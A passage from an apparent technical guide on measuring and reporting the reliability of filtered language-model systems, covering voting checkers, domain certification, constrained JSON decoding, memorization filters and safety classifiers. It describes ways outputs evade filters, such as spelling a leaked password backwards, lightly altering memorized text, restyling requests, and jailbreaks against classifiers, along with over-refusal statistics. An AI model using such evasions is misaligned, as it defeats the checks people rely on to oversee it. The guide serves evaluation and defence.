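When a system makes only one attempt, a false rejection leaves the user with nothing. Iyengar looked at an AI agent that fixed 32.5% of a set of software problems with one attempt and no filter. Adding a language model to check the fixes lowered the figure to 25.1%, because the checker rejected some correct fixes and the agent could not try again. Whether this drop matters depends on how the evaluator scores unanswered requests.

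A filter's miss rate, the share of wrong outputs it accepts, also depends on the generator it checks. Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found more false passes from weaker models, but they measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, so the two results need not conflict.

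A stronger model can release fewer wrong programs even when the tests miss a larger share of its errors. Suppose a weak model writes a wrong program 90% of the time and the tests miss 1.5% of its errors, while a strong model writes a wrong program 10% of the time and the tests miss 31%. If the tests accept all correct programs, 11.9% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3.3% of the strong model's. A developer who changes the generator has to measure the miss rate again, even if the filter stays the same.

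### A filter that takes a vote

Watts and Sokol designed their password chatbot's filter to let a developer make violations as rare as they want. The developer chooses how many checkers vote on each output and how many must approve it. Adding checkers costs more, and requiring more approvals rejects more outputs, so Watts and Sokol wanted a way to find the cheapest combination for any target failure rate.

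Two methods have been proposed for predicting the failure rate. Both start with a sample of outputs that people have marked as good or bad. Fifty checkers then judge each output.

The simpler estimator uses three averages: the share of outputs that are bad, the chance that one checker approves a bad output, and the chance that one checker approves a good output. The binomial distribution converts the two approval rates into the chance that a bad output gets enough votes, m, and the chance that a good output does, 1 − f. The predicted failure rate is then pm/(1 − r).

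This method treats all bad outputs as equally convincing. Suppose a checker approves bad outputs 20% of the time on average. If every bad output had that approval rate, only 1.7% would get at least four of six votes. But the same average could come from 90% of bad outputs having a 12% approval rate and the other 10% having a 92% rate. About 10% would then get at least four votes, nearly all of them outputs with the 92% rate. Adding voters makes the calculation far less accurate. With 20 voters and a threshold of 14, it gives a miss rate of about two in a million, while the true rate is still about 10%.

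The second estimator avoids this by keeping a separate approval rate for each output in the sample. It calculates each output's chance of release and averages the results. Watts and Sokol recommend it when the developer can collect enough data, because a small sample may contain few or none of the convincing failures.

Two experiments tested both estimators, and each ran until the system had accepted 1,000 outputs. In the first, GPT-4o-mini solved a problem about the roots of a quadratic equation. A scripted user then wrongly claimed that the answer was 5 and asked the model to reconsider. Without checkers, the model ended with a wrong answer in 62 of 100 sampled conversations. The second experiment used the password chatbot, which ran on GPT-3.5.

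| | Mathematics problem | Password chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in the sample without checkers | 62% | 22% |
| Outputs drawn for 1,000 accepted | 2,405 | 1,137 |
| Failure rate predicted by the simple estimator | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Failure rate predicted by the second estimator | 17.2% | 4.2% |
| Failure rate observed | 15.6% | 3.2% |
| 95% confidence interval | 13.4% to 17.8% | 2.3% to 4.5% |

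Voting clearly helped in both cases. On the mathematics problem, each accepted answer cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked answer, close to the predictions of 6.4 and 6.5.

The system probably released outputs with only three of six approvals, although the paper gives the threshold as four. The paper's formulas reproduce its published predictions only with a threshold of three. With a threshold of four, the simple estimator would have predicted failure rates of under 4% and about 0.35%. In the mathematics experiment, the system accepted 42% of answers, close to the 43% expected with a threshold of three and well above the 31% expected with four.

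The simple estimator's prediction of 2.2% for the password chatbot was also less accurate than it looks, because two errors partly cancelled out. The estimator used a violation rate of 22% and a miss rate of 8%, but the actual rates were about 15% and 19%. With the correct violation rate, it would have predicted 1.4%, less than half the observed rate of 3.2%.

### The claim of one failure in a trillion

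When Watts and Sokol chose the best settings at each cost, both estimators gave failure rates that fell exponentially as cost rose. With the second estimator, the rate fell tenfold each time the cost rose by 9.9 times that of an unchecked answer on the mathematics problem, or by 13.4 times on the password task. Extrapolating from these trends, they concluded that a failure rate of one in a trillion was achievable at about 109 times the cost of an unchecked answer on the mathematics problem and 160 times on the password task. With the simple estimator, the corresponding figures were only 50 and 41 times.

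They also proved that the exponential fall continues indefinitely, provided that the output with the highest approval rate is safe. As the developer adds voters and raises the threshold, every other output becomes rarer relative to that one, and in the limit the system releases nothing else. The password is safe if that output is "I can't do that", but if it is a leak that the checkers fail to detect, more voting makes the leak more common.

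The condition has to hold for every output the generator could write, even very rare ones. It held in both samples, but the password sample had only 50 replies. A kind of leak that every checker misses could make up 6% of all replies and still have about a 5% chance of being absent from a sample that small. The data therefore can't rule out a failure rate of several per cent, let alone one in a trillion. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee the condition when there are so many possible replies.

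Evidence from other judges suggests that convincing errors are common. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems, each judged by eight language models. In a third of cases, at least six of the eight accepted the wrong answer. Using a majority of nine votes instead of one vote raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On the GPQA science questions, however, nine votes cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. These results come from majority votes, and Watts and Sokol allow much stricter thresholds. But a strict threshold can separate good outputs from bad ones with few votes only if their approval rates are far apart. If checkers approve the best safe reply 99.5% of the time and an unsafe one 99% of the time, reaching one in a trillion would take well over 10,000 votes per reply.

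Hard requests are a further problem, because each experiment used a single prompt and the system has no attempt limit. Suppose one customer in a billion finds an attack that always makes the chatbot leak. The system will keep generating leaks until the checkers miss one. That alone would make the failure rate a thousand times higher than the claim. An attempt limit would help, because the system would usually give up on such a request.

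No one could confirm the figure directly either, because by the rule of three that would take three trillion released outputs without a single failure. The experiments support a reduction to 15.6% on one prompt and 3.2% on another. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and advise developers to run their own tests before relying on the method.

### A guarantee that weakens with each attempt

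*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on what a filtered system releases without assuming anything about the user's prompt. The system is a chatbot that should stay on one subject, such as health advice. It uses an ordinary language model as the generator and a much smaller guide model trained only on text about the permitted subject. The filter rejects a proposed reply if the generator assigns it a far higher probability than the guide does. If the filter rejects every allowed attempt, the system declines to answer.

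Let G(y) be the guide's probability for a reply y, N the number of tokens in the reply, and t the strictness setting, where a lower t is stricter. The filter accepts y only if the generator's probability for it is at most 2^(tN) × G(y). One attempt therefore can't release y with a higher probability than that, and k attempts give it at most k chances:

Probability of releasing y ≤ k × 2^(tN) × G(y)

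The guide doesn't take the prompt as input, so an attacker can't raise G(y) by rewording the request. If an attack makes the generator very likely to write a forbidden reply, the filter rejects that reply.

Raising the attempt limit from one to three triples the bound, but the actual increase is usually smaller. Emde and colleagues show that retries multiply the probability of an accepted reply by (1 − r^k)/(1 − r), where r is the probability that the filter rejects an attempt and k is the attempt limit. This is also the mean number of attempts. With r = 0.113 and k = 3, the multiplier is 1.13. A guarantee has to cover a multiplier close to 3, however, because an attacker could choose a prompt for which the filter rejects almost everything.

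Retries may still be worth the looser bound. In a test on medical questions with a single attempt, the researchers set the filter so that no off-topic reply in their test set could have a probability above 1 in 100,000. The filter then rejected 15% of acceptable replies. If those rejections were independent, the filter would reject three acceptable replies in a row only 0.3% of the time, and allowing three attempts would raise the bound to 3 in 100,000. The researchers report that allowing more attempts greatly improved acceptance and weakened the guarantee only slightly. Stricter bounds had a larger drawback, lowering the system's score on a medical benchmark from 73.4% to 66.7% at 1 in 100,000 and to 47.7% at 1 in 10 billion.

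The guarantee covers each forbidden reply separately. A chatbot could word advice on tax fraud in very many ways, and the total probability of all of them could be much higher than the bound for any one. Emde and colleagues say calculating this total is impractical, so they report the worst case among a finite set of off-topic replies.

### When the generator learns why it failed

All the formulas above assume that a rejection doesn't affect the next attempt at the same request. Re-prompting with the filter's error message breaks this assumption, because the violation rate and the miss rate can both change between rounds.

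Feedback to the generator after a rejection can lower or raise the violating share of released outputs. In the example where all requests are alike and the limit is two attempts, if the error message lowers the violation rate on the second attempt from 10% to 2%, the violating share falls from 0.56% to 0.51%. But the generator might learn to satisfy the filter without meeting the requirement. For example, a chatbot told that its reply contained the password might spell the password backwards. If the violation rate on the second attempt stayed at 10% but the filter missed half of the violations on that attempt, the violating share would rise to 1.07%.

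The developer therefore needs separate rates for each round. With r₁ as the rejection probability in the first round, r₂ in the second, and so on:

Unanswered share = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_k

Violating share = (p₁m₁ + r₁p₂m₂ + r₁r₂p₃m₃ + …) / (1 − r₁ × r₂ × … × r_k)

The rates for the second round must come from requests that reached that round, because those requests are harder than average. Each round also needs its own audit sample. In the example above, the second round supplies only about 11% of released outputs but more than half of the violations, so a small random sample of all released outputs could easily miss most of them.

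## Interpret a rate of 100 per cent

A developer can truthfully report a rate of 100% if the filter accepted every released output, if the software makes a certain mistake impossible, or if a test found no failures. These claims look the same in a results table but need different evidence.

### Four meanings of a perfect score

| What the 100% means | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The filter accepted everything released | A toxicity classifier approved every reply | A log showing that no output bypassed the filter |
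| The software enforces a rule | Constrained decoding removes every token that would break the JSON format | A precise rule, a correct checker and a list of cases in which enforcement doesn't apply |
| A test found no failures | An audit of 2,000 replies found no toxic ones | The sample size, the way the auditor chose the sample, and an independent check |
| Every output meets the requirement | The system will never release a toxic reply | A proof, which is possible only if the requirement is a formal rule |

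The filter's approval is the weakest evidence for a rate of 100 per cent, because the filter also approves every violation it misses, such as the password chatbot's 32 unsafe replies.

Enforcing a formal rule gives a much stronger guarantee than relying on a classifier, because a correct checker for such a rule makes no mistakes. A program can determine exactly whether a file is valid JSON, while a toxicity classifier only estimates whether people would find a reply toxic. Whether the system rejects whole outputs or removes tokens one at a time, an invalid file can't reach the user as long as every output goes through the check.

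If a test of 2,000 outputs finds no violations, the true violation rate may still be above zero. By the rule of three, the test supports only the claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.15%. This claim applies only to the kinds of request included in the test.

No program can test without error whether a reply is harmless or a summary is accurate. For requirements like these, a developer can report at most an upper bound on the failure rate. If the requirement is that a file be valid JSON, the rule the filter checks is the same as the requirement, so a claim of 100% can be true.

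### OpenAI's 93% and 100%

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) announced a feature that makes a model's replies follow the developer's JSON schema. OpenAI trained a new model, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, to understand complicated schemas, and the model scored 93% on OpenAI's benchmark. OpenAI considered this too unreliable for developers, so it added constrained decoding, which raised the score to 100%.

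The software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid output, and uses it to decide which tokens to remove at each step. Suppose the schema requires a single numeric field called "value". The output can start with an opening brace, but once the model has written `{"val`, a second opening brace would be invalid, so the software removes it from the options.

The trained model alone scores 93%, and the software adds the other 7 points. OpenAI didn't publish the size of its benchmark. If it had 200 schemas, a perfect score would rule out only failure rates above 1.5%. The case for the guarantee therefore depends mainly on how the software works, and the benchmark is a useful test for bugs.

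More training might have raised the 93%, but it couldn't have guaranteed valid outputs. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard fine-tuning never reduces a token's probability to exactly zero. A well-trained model may therefore complete a long test without a failure and still be able to produce invalid outputs.

OpenAI also listed cases in which the output may not follow the schema or may still be wrong. Most of them remain in OpenAI's developer documentation from August 2026:

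| Exception in the 2024 announcement | Documentation in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| The model refuses an unsafe request | Still applies; the refusal appears in a separate field |
| The output reaches its token limit or another stopping condition | Still applies to the token limit; the response is incomplete |
| The schema uses unsupported features | Still applies; the service returns an error |
| A value inside valid JSON is wrong | Still applies; OpenAI suggests clearer instructions, examples or simpler tasks |
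| Parallel function calls, in which the model calls several tools at once, may not match the schema | Function calling has a separate guide, which developers should check before relying on the guarantee |

In the same documentation, OpenAI writes that the model will "always" follow the schema and that developers don't need to validate or retry badly formatted responses. Later, it tells them to handle refusals and incomplete responses. A developer who read only the first statement might write a program that crashes whenever a response stops early.

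The rate also depends on whether the denominator includes these exceptions. If 3% of requests end in a refusal or a truncated reply and all the other replies follow the schema, the rate is 100% of completed replies but 97% of requests. The rate for completed replies also excludes unsupported schemas, which included most of the long ones in JSONSchemaBench.

### Comparing an enforced model with an older one

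OpenAI's headline compared the new model's 100% with a score of less than 40% for an older model, gpt-4-0613. OpenAI didn't say how it ran the older model, but the low score strongly suggests that enforcement was off. If so, the comparison combines a better model with a new piece of software:

| Comparison | Older model | Newer model | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | Under 40% | 100% | Better model and enforcement together |
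| Neither model with enforcement | Under 40% | 93% | Better model |
| Both models with enforcement | Not published | 100% | Any difference that remains after enforcement |

The second row is the fairest comparison of the models, provided that both received the same instructions and schemas. It shows a gain of more than 53 percentage points, so most of the improvement came from the model.

The missing figure in the last row would probably be close to 100%. OpenAI said that enforcement for function calls also worked on gpt-4-0613 and would make its outputs match the developer's definition. A customer using the older model could therefore have fixed most format errors by turning on enforcement. The newer model might still have been better at choosing the values, which a format score doesn't measure.

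### Valid JSON with the wrong values

Enforcing a format can hide a mistake that would otherwise be obvious. Suppose a company uses a model to extract event dates from emails, and its schema requires a date in every reply. If an email contains no date, an unconstrained model might write "no date given", which the company's software would detect as a format error. With enforcement on, every completed reply contains a date, so the model has to make one up. OpenAI warns that a model may invent values if the input has nothing to do with the schema. Developers can reduce this risk by allowing an empty (null) value and telling the model when to use it.

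Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, measured how often models put the right values into JSON. They gave 21 models a passage of text, a question and a schema. The benchmark has 5,000 records based on Wikipedia passages, 209 based on PDF documents and 115 based on meetings. The models received the documents and meetings as text, so the test didn't depend on their ability to process images or sound.

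The JSON pass rate is the share of replies that match the schema. Value accuracy is the average share of values that exactly match the correct answer, and a reply that fails the schema scores zero. Across all three sources, every model had a JSON pass rate above 84%, but none had a value accuracy above 80.4%. GPT-5.4 had the highest pass rate, 99.3%, and a value accuracy of 79.8%. On the Wikipedia records, 99.97% of its replies matched the schema, but only 48.6% matched the correct answer in full.

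In one meeting, participants described a product for people aged "15 to 35 years", but a model returned "25 to 35". A format checker would accept either answer.

Part of the gap comes from strict scoring. A model that wrote "First of December" instead of "December 1st" got no credit, and neither did one that gave the right items in a different order from the answer key. Singh and colleagues also calculated a softer score that gives partial credit for shared words. The highest result on that measure was 86.9%, so strict scoring explains only some of the errors. (The researchers' company appears to make one of the tested models, Interfaze-Beta, which came sixth overall.)

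Because invalid replies score zero, dividing value accuracy by the JSON pass rate gives the accuracy of the valid replies alone:

| Model | JSON pass rate | Value accuracy | Accuracy of valid replies (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.3% | 79.8% | 80.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 96.5% | 80.4% | 83.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.5% | 66.7% | 78.9% |

GPT-OSS-20B is 13 percentage points behind GPT-5.4 on value accuracy but only 1.4 points behind on valid replies. Enforcing the format could therefore help GPT-OSS-20B a lot, although its invalid replies may come from harder records. Enforcing the format could raise GPT-5.4's score by at most 0.7 points, because 0.7% of its replies were invalid.

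### When enforcement doesn't reach 100%

The main results came from models that had the schema in their prompts. Singh and colleagues also tested three models on the 115 meeting records with the schema passed to the provider for enforcement:

| Model | JSON pass rate, prompt only | JSON pass rate, enforcement requested | Value accuracy, prompt only | Value accuracy, enforcement requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
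| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 95.6% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% | 86.9% | 19.0% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% | 80.8% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

None of the models reached 100%, and GPT-5.4's pass rate fell by about seven records. Singh and colleagues don't explain the fall. Some replies may have reached the limit of 2,048 tokens, or OpenAI's service may have rejected some schemas. Either would fit OpenAI's list of exceptions, but the published rates don't separate truncated replies, errors and refusals from completed replies that break the schema. The test was also small and used only the longest source texts, so it is weak evidence of how often enforcement fails in general. It does show that evaluators need to measure the pass rate even with enforcement on.

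Enforcement can also let invalid outputs through because the checker covers only part of the rule. Lipkin and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on real JSON schemas with a checker that read each document as the model wrote it. The checker could detect some schema violations early, but others were detectable only in the complete document. Step-by-step enforcement raised the share of valid documents from 68.3% to 78.1%.

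In another task, the model had to write text that matched a pattern, and the checker allowed a partial output only if it could still lead to a valid full output. Enforcement raised the success rate from 57.0% to 99.3%. A developer who claims 100% therefore has to show that the checker covers the whole rule, not only that the system used constrained decoding.

Writing such a checker is difficult, partly because a model's tokens don't correspond neatly to the units of a grammar. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, give the example of a language with operators named bvand, bvlshr and bvor. After the model writes "bv", all three are still possible, so the software has to keep track of the unfinished name and allow only tokens that continue one of the three. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) proposes working out in advance how the model's vocabulary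 fits the grammar's units. A bug in this step could let invalid outputs through or block valid ones. Running a separate validator on finished outputs is an easy way to find bugs that let invalid outputs through.

### A perfect filter against copying

A checker can catch every violation of its rule and still fail to meet the requirement. Language models sometimes memorize passages from their training data, which can expose private information or infringe copyright. One possible defense is to stop the model from repeating any long passage word for word.

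Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues built a filter of this kind in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022). Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether it would complete a fixed-length sequence that appears in the training data. If it would, the filter removes that token and the model picks another. The filter uses a compact data structure that sometimes blocks a new sequence by mistake but never allows one that it has stored, so its success rate is 100% by its own rule.

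Ippolito and colleagues found that when a filter blocked exact copies of memorized text, models still reproduced it with small changes. A model might misspell a word, change the punctuation or write "&" instead of "and", then continue with the memorized passage. The filter would find no match, even though a reader would see almost the same text.

They found a similar weakness in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant with an option to block suggestions that match public code. Asking for the code in a slightly different style got past this filter.

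To estimate how much copying an exact-match filter would miss, the researchers used BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. They counted an output as memorized if its BLEU score against the original was above 0.75. Among unfiltered outputs, they found up to twice as many memorized ones this way as with exact matching. In the worst case, about half of the copies would have passed an exact-match filter. They caution that, with this threshold, they may have counted some outputs that people wouldn't consider copies and missed others that people would.

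Even the claim that the filter blocks every exact copy depends on which sequences it stores. Storing every ten-token sequence from an 800-gigabyte training set would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. The researchers reduced this to 1.6 gigabytes by storing only sequences that appeared more than once, because models are most likely to memorize repeated text. That compromise is sensible, but the smaller filter isn't guaranteed to block a sequence that appears only once, such as a private address on a single web page.

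### How enforcement changes the outputs

A rate of 100% also doesn't measure whether enforcement changes the proportions of the valid outputs. Rejecting whole outputs preserves those proportions, while removing tokens one at a time, also called masking, can distort them.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, use a simple grammar to show why. It allows the string 00000 and any five-digit string of zeros and ones that starts with 1, which makes 17 valid strings. Suppose a model writes five digits and chooses each one at random, so that all 32 possible strings are equally likely:

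| Output | Model alone | Rejecting whole outputs | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/2 |
| Each of the 16 strings starting with 1 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/32 |
| The 15 invalid strings together | 15/32 | 0 | 0 |

Masking allows both 0 and 1 as the first digit because each can lead to a valid string, so the model starts with 0 half of the time. The only valid string that starts with 0 is 00000, so the software forces the remaining four digits, and half of the outputs are 00000. Rejecting whole strings avoids this problem because the system discards most strings that start with 0 as invalid. It takes 1.9 attempts on average to produce a valid string.

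An evaluator can still recover the unenforced rate by multiplying Z, the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step, across the steps of each output and then averaging the products. The product is 1/16 for 00000 and 1 for every other valid string. Masking produces 00000 half of the time and another valid string the other half, so the average is 17/32, the share of the model's outputs that would be valid without masking.

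The distortion can affect whether a model follows its instructions. Park and colleagues asked Mixtral, an open language model, for a string of zeros and ones that ended in 1. Without a grammar, it followed the instruction about 90% of the time. With masking and the grammar above, it did so only 30% of the time, because masking often forced it to output 00000. A report that gave only the share of outputs allowed by the grammar would show 100% and omit this drop.

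For real tasks, the size of the effect varies. Lipkin and colleagues compared step-by-step enforcement with a method that develops several outputs in parallel and gives less weight to those that have few valid continuations left. The parallel method raised accuracy from 18.0% to 52.8% on writing formal descriptions of goals, and from 78.1% to 90.3% on the JSON schemas. It made no difference to the quality of generated molecules. The researchers think step-by-step enforcement did less harm on the molecule task because the checker could tell exactly which partial outputs had a valid continuation. Some of the gain on the other tasks may come from checking complete outputs, which step-by-step enforcement didn't do.

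#### Reducing the distortion

Rejecting whole outputs is exact, but it is slow if the model rarely follows the rule. If the system limits the number of attempts, the relative probabilities of the accepted outputs are still correct for each request, but easy requests make up a larger share of the answers.

Kim, Thonet and colleagues propose a compromise called GUARD. They first train or prompt a model to follow the rule more often, then reject any whole outputs that still break it. The trained model may no longer have the same relative probabilities as the original, but it needs fewer attempts. They measure the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If the ideal distribution is the original model's valid outputs in their original proportions, then:

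KL(ideal, trained model) = KL(ideal, released outputs) + ln(1 / acceptance rate)

Neither term on the right can be negative, so training the model to be closer to the ideal limits both the distortion and the number of attempts. If the divergence on the left is 0.5, for example, the system accepts at least 61% of outputs, because ln(1/0.61) is about 0.5.

A system can also correct the token probabilities directly. To do this correctly, it multiplies each allowed token's probability by the chance that the unconstrained model would go on to produce a valid output. In the example with five digits, that chance is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1. Multiplying each by the digit's original probability of 1/2 and rescaling gives probabilities of 1/17 and 16/17 for the first digit, as required.

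For real grammars, nobody can calculate these chances exactly in a reasonable time, so researchers estimate them. Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, refines its estimates using earlier outputs. Once it has generated 00000, it has recorded that nearly everything else the model might write after a 0 would be invalid, so it makes a 0 less likely next time. Its outputs approach the right proportions as it draws more samples, but a developer who needs only one output gets no benefit.

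Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model on 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar. The model uses the current position in the grammar and a possible next token to predict whether the output will be valid. On grammars for bit-vector formulas and database queries, the KL divergence from the ideal distribution under their method, SHIM, was on average between a fifth and a quarter of that under masking. SHIM took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long. Because SHIM only adjusts the probabilities of allowed tokens, the format is still guaranteed.

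*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2025) also allows some distortion to reduce resampling. A developer who reports a rate of 100% should therefore name the method, because "all outputs were valid" could describe any of these systems.

### When 100% is the right figure

Despite these limits, an enforced rate of 100% is often what a user needs. Suppose a program makes 20 calls to a model and stops at the first format error. If each call has a 93% chance of success and errors are independent, the program finishes only 23% of the time (0.93²⁰). With enforcement, format errors no longer stop it, apart from the listed exceptions. A customer who always uses the model with enforcement on has little reason to care about the 93%. Similarly, a chemist who uses a molecule generator with its bond check on may not care how many invalid molecules it would produce without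 the check.

If each attempt succeeds 93% of the time, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 99.97% of the time. But retries don't help with a schema that the model can never follow. Constrained decoding with a complete checker works on those schemas too, and it doesn't need retries.

Enforcement can help weaker models in particular. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) reports that when the constraint matched the code the model was supposed to write, constrained decoding helped Gemma-2-2B more than the much larger Qwen-2.5-32B.

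A formal guarantee also holds for requests that no one thought to test. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model writes database queries, and the schema allows only one table, called "orders". With enforcement on, no request can make the model name a different table in that field. A test of 10,000 ordinary requests with no failures couldn't support that claim. The model could still retrieve another customer's orders, so the database needs its own access controls.

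## Report safety rates for models behind content classifiers

Content classifiers, which estimate whether a request or reply is harmful, need different reporting from format checkers for three reasons. Harm is harder to judge than format, and even experts can disagree about how much detail makes a chemistry answer dangerous. A safety test normally counts a blocked request as a success, while a format test counts a missing file as a failure. Some users also work hard to get harmful answers, but few people try to make a model write bad JSON.

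Because a block counts as a success, a system that blocks everything scores 100% on a test of harmful requests. Even a useful system can get most of its score from blocking. Suppose an evaluator sends 1,000 harmful requests, the classifier blocks 900, and 20 of the other 100 get a harmful answer. The system is safe on 98% of requests, but its enforced rate, which covers only released answers, is 80%. The 98% is the right figure for someone who wants to know how often misuse succeeds, but a report should also give the share of harmless requests that the system wrongly blocks.

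### Wrongly blocked requests

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a test with both figures. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 without some of Fable 5's classifiers. Anthropic gave several models 61 malicious and 61 permitted requests in its coding tool, ten times each. The permitted requests were on sensitive subjects, such as testing a website for weaknesses. No classifier was active, so the refusals came from the models themselves.

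| Model | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 95.41% | 91.12% |
| Opus 4.8 | 95.24% | 94.84% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 99.64% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 76.60% | 97.33% |

Judged on the first column alone, Mythos Preview looks best. But it also failed to complete about 9% of the permitted requests, while Mythos 5 completed nearly all of them. (With only 61 prompts of each kind, a gap of five percentage points amounts to about three prompts.)

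A developer can report wrong blocks as a share of harmless requests or as a share of all blocks, and the two figures can differ greatly. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier blocks 500, including 95 of the harmful ones. The other 405 blocked requests are harmless, so the classifier wrongly blocks 0.04% of harmless requests, yet 81% of its blocks are wrong. Ordinary users care about the first figure, while the second matters to a company that plans to treat a block as evidence against a user, for example by suspending the account.

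Wrong blocks cluster by topic, so a report should give one wrong-block rate for ordinary traffic and another for harmless requests on the subjects the classifier covers.

### Bare models and guarded systems in AILuminate

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI tests. According to MLCommons, the official test uses 12,000 private prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, hate and privacy. A group of AI models judges whether each response violates the benchmark's standard.

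A system earns the top grade, Excellent, if fewer than 0.1% of its responses are violations. The lower grades depend on how the system compares with a reference built from two small open-weight models. Very Good, for instance, requires less than half as many violations as the reference.

The prompts represent hazardous situations, and the grade depends only on violations. A chatbot that answered every prompt with "I can't help with that" would therefore earn an Excellent. A buyer choosing a product by these grades also needs a separate test of how often it wrongly blocks requests.

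MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* has 15 systems on its English list, all from 2024 or earlier, and labels each by how MLCommons tested it. A "Model" is a standalone model. An "API" is whatever the company provides through its developer service, which may include filters. A "Recipe" is a combination of models and filters that MLCommons set up following the developer's instructions.

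Two Mistral models, Mistral Large and the smaller Ministral 8B, appear both as a plain API and as a recipe with output moderation. The list seems to be ordered from best grade to worst, and alphabetically within each grade. If so, moderation raised both models by at least one grade. But the plain versions may also be filtered, because the "API" label allows for filters.

MLCommons divides its French list more clearly into "AI Systems", which may include filters, and "Bare Models", which have none. Mistral Large with output moderation is rated Very Good as a system, and Gemma 2 9B is rated Good as a bare model. These ratings don't show that Mistral Large is the safer model, because the French list doesn't include it without moderation. On the English list, Gemma 2 9B is rated Very Good and ranks above Mistral Large with or without moderation.

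MLCommons built its evaluator by combining and fine-tuning openly available safety models. Its descriptions of the benchmark don't say whether a tested system may filter its outputs with the same models. If one did, the filter and the evaluator would probably miss many of the same violations. Kovacs and colleagues found a similar problem when they chose and graded translations with related metrics. MLCommons could reduce this risk by requiring developers to name their filters and by having people grade a sample of the responses.

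### How many clean responses the top grade takes

By the rule of three, 3,000 responses without a violation are enough to support a claim of fewer than 0.1%. AILuminate's 12,000 prompts leave room for a few violations, but fewer than the grade itself allows:

| Violations among 12,000 responses | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.025% |
| 6 | 0.05% | 0.099% |
| 11 | 0.092% | 0.15% |
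| 12 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

A system with 11 violations would earn an Excellent grade, although its true violation rate could be as high as 0.15%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%, MLCommons would have to find no more than six violations.

MLCommons also grades each hazard separately. If it divides the prompts evenly, each hazard has 1,000 prompts, and a single violation would lose the top grade. Even zero violations would support only a claim that the true violation rate is below 0.3%.

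If the evaluator wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless responses, even a system with no violations would probably miss the top grade. MLCommons lists evaluator errors among the benchmark's main sources of uncertainty. It also warns that a good result means only that the test found no critical weakness, not that the model is safe.

### Attack success with and without classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the same model with and without a filter. The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, trained one classifier to check requests and another to check replies as the model writes them. The training examples came from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. The aim was to stop jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

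Jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 86% of the time without the classifiers and less than 5% of the time with them. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. They also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

The 86% is not a general measure of how easily people could misuse Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To build the test, the researchers discarded any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, a version without safety training. Another of their tests used a random sample of prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier set of classifiers. It included many failed attempts, and the success rates were much lower:

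| Safeguards in place | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None (helpful-only model) | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and request classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

With safety training but no classifiers, attacks therefore succeeded 86% of the time in one test and 14% in the other. The classifiers' miss rates are much closer. If every attack that got past the classifiers would also have worked without them, they missed less than 6% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in the first test (5/86) and about 4% in the second (0.5/14). The miss rate is often more useful for evaluating a filter because it depends less on how many weak attacks the evaluator included.

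The table also shows why "without safeguards" is ambiguous. It can mean a model with safety training but no classifiers, or a model with neither. Testing the first measures the unenforced rate of the product's generator. The second, a helpful-only model, is a different generator because safety training changes the model itself.

#### Two versions of the classifiers

In the best-known result from the same paper, an estimated 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. None of them found one. But they were attacking a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The increase of 0.38 points was measured on a later version, which covered only chemical weapons and which they didn't attack.

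No version of the classifiers both withstood 3,000 hours of attack and refused only 0.38% more requests, so it would be wrong to report the two results as if they described one system. When the researchers applied the later method to the prototype's wider range of subjects, the classifiers had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on ordinary traffic.

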